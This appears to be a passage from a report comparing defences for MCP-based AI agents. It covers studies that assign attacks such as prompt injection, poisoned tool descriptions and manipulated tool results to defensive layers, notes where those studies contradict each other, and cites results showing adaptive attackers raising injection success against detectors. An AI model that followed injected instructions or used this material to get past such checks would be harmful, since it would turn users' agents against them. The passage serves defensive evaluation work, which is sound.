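Many comparisons of MCP defences involve no attacks at all. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, sorted 49 attacks by the layer that should stop them. For each attack they named a primary layer, the earliest point with enough information and authority to prevent it, and a secondary layer to limit the damage if that fails. Some of the primary layers are:

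| Attack | Primary layer |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Model provider |
| Instructions in a file, theft of credentials | Host |
| Manipulated tool result | Server |
| Poisoned tool description | Registry, where people find servers |
| Interception of messages | Network connection |
| Command execution through a flaw in the client | Client |

There are two layers because a tool can turn malicious after approval. The registry can check only the description it receives, and the harmful behaviour appears later, when the host runs the tool.

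None of the six layers is a proxy, although several of the 13 defences in the study are. Ana can use the list of layers to find attacks where someone else has to act first, but not to work out what a proxy should do, because a proxy does some of the work of the host, the client and the network.

The study also marks which of the 49 attacks each defence covers. A defence gets the mark if its design could reasonably detect, block or limit the attack, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues say this isn't measured accuracy. A defence that catches 40% of attacks would get the same mark as one that catches 99%. Eleven of the 13 defences get the mark for tool poisoning, eight for prompt injection and six for instructions in files.

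Its percentages are hard to use because the tables are inconsistent. One shows ToolHive, a program for managing MCP servers, catching all the registry attacks, and another shows it catching none.

*MCP-38* reports a bleaker result from comparing five tools with its 38 threat categories. Enkrypt AI's scanner, MCP-Scan and Akto's proxy each cover four categories, Promptfoo's proxy covers three and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard covers two. The text gives their combined coverage as "at most 18", but the categories listed for each tool add up to only 10 different ones. None of the five tools covers indirect prompt injection, the category for a hostile document in Ana's inbox. Here too, the result comes only from this comparison, and the paper describes no detection test.

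The two studies contradict each other on MCP-Scan. Rostamzadeh and colleagues credit it with covering prompt injection, which they define to include hostile text in tool results, but *MCP-38* does not credit it with that coverage. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also classify it only as a scanner to run before use, whereas *MCP-38* lists runtime proxy rules among its methods. The studies may have examined different versions or used different criteria. Either way, someone choosing a proxy could cite whichever study supports their choice, but would still have to run the attacks to learn what the proxy catches.

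### What an honest claim must state

A low attack success rate is most misleading when the attacks were fixed in advance. In Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-4o mini, the injection detector PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once an automated attacker could revise its text after each failure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap across several defences on a small model, where average attack success rose from 21.7% to 41.8%.

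Rules about actions seem to resist attacks better than detectors do. Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls, kept attack success low in Ma and colleagues' test. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the published figures for such defences come from attacks chosen before the defence existed. It also gives an example of a drawback that attack results alone would not show: CaMeL let no injections within its threat model succeed on AgentDojo, but it completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent.

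A headline figure can mislead even when the data are sound. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point to a study of MCP servers whose abstract reports a reduction in successful attacks of up to 94%, while its table gives average reductions of 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3% for the three controls tested.

Anyone who publishes a figure for a proxy should state at least:

- the versions of the proxy, host, model and servers, and the date of the test
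- the active rules and thresholds, including every exception
- the harmless and hostile traffic, with the number of different attacks, the results without the proxy, and whether anyone had tuned the rules on the same texts
- how the count treats referrals, and who or what answered them
- whether the attackers knew about the proxy and could change their attacks after a refusal
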